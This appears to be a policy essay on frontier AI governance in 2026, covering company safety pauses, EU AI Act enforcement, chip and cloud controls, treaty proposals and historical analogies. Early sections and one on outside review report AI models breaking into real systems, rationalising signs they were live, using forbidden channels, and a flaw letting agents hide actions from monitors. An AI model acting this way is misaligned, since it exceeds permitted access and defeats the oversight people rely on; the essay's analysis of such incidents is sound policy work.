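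On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside testing company had left an internet connection open by mistake. After the incidents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. In April, before the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them.

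### Why the companies paused

Almost everything known about the reasons comes from the companies. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. It also said that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in its models: they seem to have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

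OpenAI probably had other motives. An AI company whose software breaks into another company faces lawsuits and anxious customers, and the June order on Anthropic's models had shown how quickly the US government could shut a model down. But there is no sign that officials demanded a pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay.

No law is known to have required any of these pauses. The Commission sent its first formal questions to AI companies in late August, after OpenAI had announced its pause, so those questions can't have caused it. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. A pause is one way to do that, but the provider normally chooses the method.

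SB 53 comes closest, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If the framework OpenAI published for California contains the same promise about Critical models, ignoring it would have broken state law. Anthropic meets such legal duties through separate compliance documents, so dropping the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't by itself change what California could enforce.

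The pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes stop without a legal order, even at a cost to themselves. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But each company decided when to stop, what to leave running and when it was safe to resume. In mid-August Anthropic judged that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

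The pauses were also short, and the two companies slowed down in the same weeks, so neither gave the other a clear chance to get ahead. Pausing this way is much easier than stopping for a long time while competitors carry on, the scenario Anthropic described in February. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would do that.

### What the European Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and order providers to correct problems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

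The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. According to Stan, refusing to answer a request for information can be enough to bring a fine.

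The AI Office sent its first requests for information within four weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

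The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They must now supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative".

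In September the Commission linked its requests to the summer's security incidents, including cases in which OpenAI's models used websites or communication channels that internal rules forbade (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). A spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure environments to test such models itself, which suggests that it can't yet do so fully. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and it has tools for complaints and whistleblowers (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

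As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider, restricted a model or announced a compulsory test. Four months is too short a time to conclude that its enforcement is weak, and its record under other laws suggests that it is willing to fine large American companies. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The harder problem is that it is unclear how far the AI Act covers in-house models like the one most involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

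### Who checks a company's own rules

A company's internal enforcement looks weak beside these powers. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too. Staff can report breaches anonymously. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy requires outside review of a risk report's substance only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important.

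Outside experts can still find things that a regulator would miss. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses. AI agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. They had access only because OpenAI allowed it, and they had no power to make it fix anything. The Commission has that power but is still building the means to test the models.

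### The case for law

The strongest argument for law is that it binds every competitor at once and outlasts a change of chief executive. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful company, but if a statute requires the pause, it won't lose them to other companies under the same statute. A new chief executive or impatient shareholders can quickly persuade a board to rewrite a safety policy, but the AI Act would remain in force.

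Anthropic largely agrees. Its February policy says that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Its reasons for dropping the pledge therefore also support passing a law.

Defenders of company commitments reply that existing law requires fairly little. SB 53 makes developers publish a framework and report incidents, whereas Anthropic's old pledge would have made it stop. A law also binds only the companies it covers. An American statute that slowed only American companies would leave them as worried about Chinese competitors as Anthropic was about its rivals in February. If a legislature is slow to weaken a law, it will usually take a long time to strengthen it too. OpenAI, by contrast, restricted its models immediately after the break-in,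 about a month before the Commission sent its first questions.

Still, the argument for law is stronger for binding rival companies, because a legislature can fix the weaknesses in today's statutes, but one company's promise cannot bind another, however it is worded.

### The case for a company's own limits

A company's own limits can go further than the law because the company may decline business or delay a model for almost any reason. Anthropic's February policy covers some in-house models, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that the policy covers such a model, whereas SB 53 requires only that developers send the state summaries, which the public can't obtain.

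This argument is strongest in defence. For about two years, Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon applied to work that the AI Act and the American state laws mostly do not cover. No statute let a regulator or a citizen enforce the same restrictions.

But the restrictions were terms of use, and safety policies may not apply as widely. Anthropic's February policy required risk reports on publicly deployed models and on some in-house ones. Its wording doesn't clearly cover a model that only a defence ministry can use.

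Terms of use also work only if the customer accepts them, and the Pentagon turned to companies that allowed all lawful uses. The table's entry on defence is therefore right but easy to overstate.

### How law and company limits depend on each other

Both cases assume that law and company limits are separate, so one can hold when the other fails. The objection is that companies help write the laws, and governments pressure companies over their limits.

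Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use safety work to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In 2024, for example, Amodei responded to California's SB 1047 by arguing that lawmakers should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early" because the science of testing AI was so young. OpenAI had advised the American government in 2023 to concentrate on developing this science. Yew and Judge argue that presenting safety techniques as protection hides their effect on regulation, but they do not claim that the techniques fail.

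Anthropic cited the immaturity of testing in 2024 as a reason against a strict law, and in 2026 as a reason to loosen its own policy. But if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that uncertainty is an equally good reason for caution. In Anthropic's favour, the uncertainty is real, the company says it put safeguards in place when it was unsure, and it supported SB 53 in 2025.

Company influence can also strengthen the law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like its own within months of the first version, and that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice then began to require such documents. The voluntary policies gave legislators a form to copy, but legislators mostly left the content to each company.

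Governments influence the limits companies set just as directly. The Trump administration punished Anthropic for limiting the Pentagon's use of its models, but used the June export order and the White House accord to press developers for stronger safeguards in other areas. A developer's safety policy may therefore reflect what its government wants as much as what the company believes.

This objection weakens the case for limits that companies set for themselves more than the case for law. A government may be able to change a company's policy just by threatening one contract, while a company that wants to change a statute has to persuade legislators, usually in public and against opponents.

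SB 53 ties the two together most closely, since a developer that promises less in its own framework also reduces what California can enforce.

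## Proposals for closing the gaps

Each escape route depends on a choice legislators made about a law, such as what triggers it, who has to report, which customers it leaves out and how many states apply it. Most of the main proposals change one of these choices, so they close one route and leave others open.

### Rules that attach to the company

A developer can avoid most of the EU AI Act's duties on a model by not placing it on the market. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing duties on the company instead of the product. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered developer would have duties for all its risky activities, including what it does with models it never sells.

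They give several reasons for preferring this to a threshold based on training computation. Such a threshold can miss small models that perform well. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and maths in 2024, but California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Training computation is also difficult to count. A regulator has to decide whether to include a failed run that engineers restarted, or the computing used to produce artificial training data, and a company can arrange its work to stay just under the threshold. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, don't come from a particular model. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would also give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

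A developer that spends $3 billion could try to stay below the threshold by splitting into four subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that other fields of law already deal with this. Bank regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one. There are also only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a sudden division into four would be obvious.

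The larger problem is the companies that the threshold leaves out. A developer that spends a few hundred million dollars copying the leaders' methods would have no duties, although its model might be as dangerous as the best model of a year earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this, but they recommend spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities become common.

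Only one legislature has to agree to a company rule, and California came close to one with SB 53, which uses both a model's training computation and the company's revenue as triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining a model threshold with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act, and the amended Act would still need some link between the company and the EU. A company rule therefore works best where developers are based. Most are in the United States, and American export controls make it hard for them to leave. The rule would also cover a developer that worked only for the armed forces, unless the legislature added an exemption, as legislatures usually have.

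### Duties on cloud and chip providers

Regulators mostly rely on developers for information about what those developers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American, European and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a second source, the cloud providers that own the data centres. Just as banks check customers for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities, cloud providers could verify what their customers report. They could also keep records, secure customers' models against theft, and cut off customers that break the rules.

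The provider's bills contain most of the information needed to calculate how much computation a developer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains the calculation, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time in seconds. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. The total is about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer divides the work equally between two providers, each sees only 6.2 × 10^25 and has no reason to report it. The providers would therefore need to share their figures.

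Such reports would make it harder to hide an unreleased model, because the provider would see the training whether or not the developer ever sold the model. They would also make training abroad less useful as a way to escape the law if the foreign provider had to report too. But a regulator couldn't learn from billing records whether the developer tested the model or which data it used. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't check this without access to the customer's code and data, though further research might let customers prove it without revealing anything else.

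Several problems could defeat the scheme. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power, as Google and Meta can from their own data centres, but these companies would again be reporting on themselves. Privacy law is another obstacle, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that large-scale monitoring of customers' activity would be legally or commercially viable. The main difficulty is that many states would have to join, since a developer could otherwise rent computing power from a provider in a country that requires no records.

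### What the United States has adopted

The American government started on part of this scheme and then abandoned it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models usable in cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In March 2026 the department also withdrew a broader plan to license chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

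Chinese companies found a way around the chip controls. They couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. This was regulatory arbitrage through the cloud, since renting gave customers the same computing power under a different legal classification.

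The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule also applies after delivery, so a Malaysian data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need permission for chips it already has. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced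 Computing* (2026)). If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit, because the government's power over remote use is as doubtful here as it was in the June order on Anthropic's models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had itself supported a bill to gain this power. The bill passed the House in January but not the Senate (Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*). Congress may soon settle the matter, because the final text of the annual defence bill is due to limit Chinese companies' remote access and require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or inventory. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it in early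 December, though Congress still has to pass the bill.

The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so it does little about safety. The Malaysian data centre must find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent, but not whether the customer tests its models, and an American developer that rents the same chips has no new safety duties. Still, the rule requires much of what Heim and colleagues asked for, including customer checks worldwide and a threshold that counts linked data centres together. Adding questions about safety would be easier than building such a system from nothing. The rule also didn't need other governments' agreement, because operators of foreign data centres want American chips, but that advantage would disappear if they could buy equally good chips elsewhere.

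### Safety terms in government purchasing

A government that buys from an AI developer can also regulate it by contract. This is the most direct answer to national-security exemptions, because a contract can require tests, protection of model weights and incident reports for work that no AI statute covers. The contract can also cover what the developer does in-house, and only the agency and the developer have to agree to it.

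American governments have often used their purchasing to impose requirements on companies. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, and the order came to cover roughly a fifth of American workers. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in a requirement that contractors show they meet its cybersecurity standards before they win a contract. A similar certification requirement for AI could include an independent test of the model and of the company's control over its own AI agents.

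Such terms can be strongly enforced. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the award.

This approach works only if the government wants the terms. President Trump was able to revoke Johnson's order on his own in January 2025, after almost sixty years. The purchasing rules in his June 2026 memorandum on national security already work against suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their models, and a defence department that wants new models quickly has little reason to demand tests that delay them. Congress could write the safety terms into the annual defence bill, so that the defence secretary couldn't drop them by memorandum. But Congress has so far left military AI mostly to the Pentagon, and the terms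 wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

### Common standards

A developer can't avoid rules by moving between countries that share them. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and proposes mutual recognition instead. A developer would keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how it trained, tested and monitored a model. Countries that shared a definition of unacceptable risk would accept one another's certificates, and a developer without a passport couldn't sell in those countries.

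*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that private regulators do the checking. Governments would decide what outcomes they want, license the regulators, and require developers to hire one. The regulators could work in many countries and compete to find better ways of testing AI. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in the design, but the proposal addresses the shortage of technical skill in government.

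Under both ideas, companies that choose and pay their own examiners will look for easy ones, and with mutual recognition an easy examiner's certificate is valid everywhere. In Europe's medical device system, for example, the French company PIP had a German firm certify its breast implants, and the certificate was valid throughout the EU. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had already received them.

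Hadfield and Clark propose that governments audit the private regulators against the required outcomes. This works for outcomes common enough to measure, such as discrimination by hiring tools, but poorly for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator's record may look perfect until one happens.

States also need to decide which policy areas justify the effort of reaching international agreement. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds the strongest case for international rules in five: oversight of computing providers, labels that show where content comes from, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The case is weaker for data privacy and the distribution of chips.

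### Agreements on a shared pace

Common standards don't remove the incentive to race, because a state may still let its developers move as fast as the standards allow. A treaty could limit the pace, for example by forbidding developers to train models above a certain amount of computation until agreed safety conditions are met. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers and that inspectors check the providers' records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part.

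The United States and China would both have to agree, as would the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines. The two governments are far from agreement. Their September announcements even gave the new talks different names. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

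Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi urged cooperation so that AI "remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included Bessent's version, and Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

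The chip controls also make the proposed bargain harder to reach. Access to chips can reward China for joining a treaty only if the United States is willing to sell them once China joins. If the controls stay in place regardless of what China does, China has more reason to build its own supply, and with its own chips it would have less to gain from the treaty.

Even a signed treaty can fail because of its wording. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on rules that miss their purpose, describes how the Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it didn't count as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979. A treaty that limited training computation would have the same problem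 if developers improved their models mainly by other means, as OpenAI did with o1.

### Hazardous waste at nuclear weapons plants

Laws have previously reached work that national governments had kept under their own control. For decades, the US Department of Energy and its predecessors ran the country's nuclear weapons plants through contractors and did most of the policing themselves. In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), which required federal facilities to follow the same federal and state hazardous-waste rules as everyone else, except where this would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, the law under which the department made weapons. The department read the exception as covering its weapons plants.

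In 1983 the department disclosed that its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost or couldn't account for more than 1,000 tonnes of mercury, some of which had entered a creek that runs through the town. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and another environmental group sued, and the state of Tennessee joined them. In April 1984 a federal judge ruled in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* that RCRA applied to the plant's chemical waste because complying with it didn't conflict with the Atomic Energy Act. The department then accepted that the rules applied to its other weapons plants, though until 1987 it disputed whether they covered waste that was both chemical and radioactive.

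States still couldn't make the department pay. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't fine it for past violations at a uranium plant near Cincinnati, because Congress hadn't clearly given up the federal government's immunity. Congress gave it up that October in the Federal Facility Compliance Act. That was 16 years after RCRA passed and almost 50 after Y-12 opened.

Several conditions made this possible. Congress had already written a general law that named federal facilities, so the judge only had to interpret an exception to it. Citizens and states could sue, and people outside the plant could find evidence, such as mercury in a creek. Because the dispute was about waste, a ruling against the department didn't dictate how it built bombs. By 1992, the end of the Cold War had also made weapons production less urgent.

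Few of these conditions exist for AI. The United States has no general federal AI statute whose exceptions a court could read narrowly, and the state laws expressly exclude risks from lawful federal activity. The evidence of harm would usually be in logs on classified servers. The EU comes closer to meeting them, since a court could read "exclusively" in Article 2(3) as strictly as the judge in Tennessee read the RCRA exception. But that clause was written to exclude military work, whereas Congress wrote RCRA to cover federal facilities.

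RCRA also has a narrower security exemption that could serve as a model. The president can exempt a federal site if the "paramount interest" of the country requires it, but for no more than a year at a time, and must report each exemption to Congress. After workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at Area 51, the secret Air Force base at Groom Lake, Nevada, President Bill Clinton exempted the base in 1995, and he and his successors kept renewing the exemption. Such an exemption can become permanent in practice, but the president has to sign it every year and Congress knows that it exists. The AI Act's exclusion has neither safeguard, and a supplier decides for itself that its product is military.

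### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into military work than any environmental law. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and keep them. The Convention, in force since April 1997, also forbids making and keeping them, and 193 states belong to it. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and held in an amount that suits that purpose. An army therefore can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison or by classifying its work as defence.

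Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons stocks, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations. They oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in Kentucky in July 2023. They also visit private factories that have never made a weapon. To protect secrets, a site may cover equipment or limit which rooms the inspectors enter, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, though none ever has.

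Serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in Geneva in 1980 and ended in 1992, and the treaty took almost five more years to come into force. The armed forces of the main powers by then had little interest in keeping chemical weapons, and Congress had ordered in 1985 that most of the American stockpile be destroyed. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 had shown the harm these weapons do. Chemical companies helped design the inspections and supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out.

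The military condition is not met for AI. Armed forces want more AI, so a treaty banning its military use would have almost no support among them. An agreement is more likely on a use that generals fear, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made a statement on that in 2024. The industrial condition is partly met, since Anthropic says that outsiders should probably oversee all frontier developers. Chips could serve as the trade restriction if only treaty members could buy them.

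Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. Britain blamed Russia, also a member, for the 2018 poisoning of a former spy in Salisbury. Although the Convention went further than any other treaty in removing security exemptions, the American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

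### Whether anyone can verify software

Critics of an AI treaty object that software is harder to inspect than chemicals or waste. A nerve agent leaves traces that a laboratory can find, but a model's weights can be copied onto a few drives, and computers running a hospital's model look the same as computers choosing military targets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a large secret weapons programme for almost two decades.

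One reply is that inspectors don't need to find the software if they can find the machines that train it. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips or more, which come from a few manufacturers, and the data centres use as much electricity as a town and are visible from the air. Tracking the chips has also become easier to defend. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called it untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that in December 2026 Nvidia announced it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips' location for American government audits. An owner might still tamper with the software, but a chip that stopped reporting would be a reason to inspect.

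A ban on chemical weapons isn't easy to verify either, because a plant that makes pesticides can have much the same equipment as one that makes nerve agents. Inspectors therefore compare records, take samples and interview staff. Computer scientists have proposed a similar check for AI, in which an inspector reruns a randomly chosen part of a training run to confirm that it produces the weights the developer recorded. The developer would have to let the inspector use its code and data, and would resist this as strongly as chemical companies once resisted letting outsiders into their factories.

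These replies work well for large training runs but poorly for what happens afterwards. Once a developer has trained a model, copies can run on far fewer chips, and a smaller model trained on its output may not need a large data centre at all. As training methods improve, a treaty would also have to lower its threshold or miss capable models. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on the pace of training fairly well, but they could hardly check the promise Bessent described, that humans will always take part in military decisions. This is because a single setting may determine whether a weapon waits for a soldier's approval, and its owner can change that setting after the inspectors leave.
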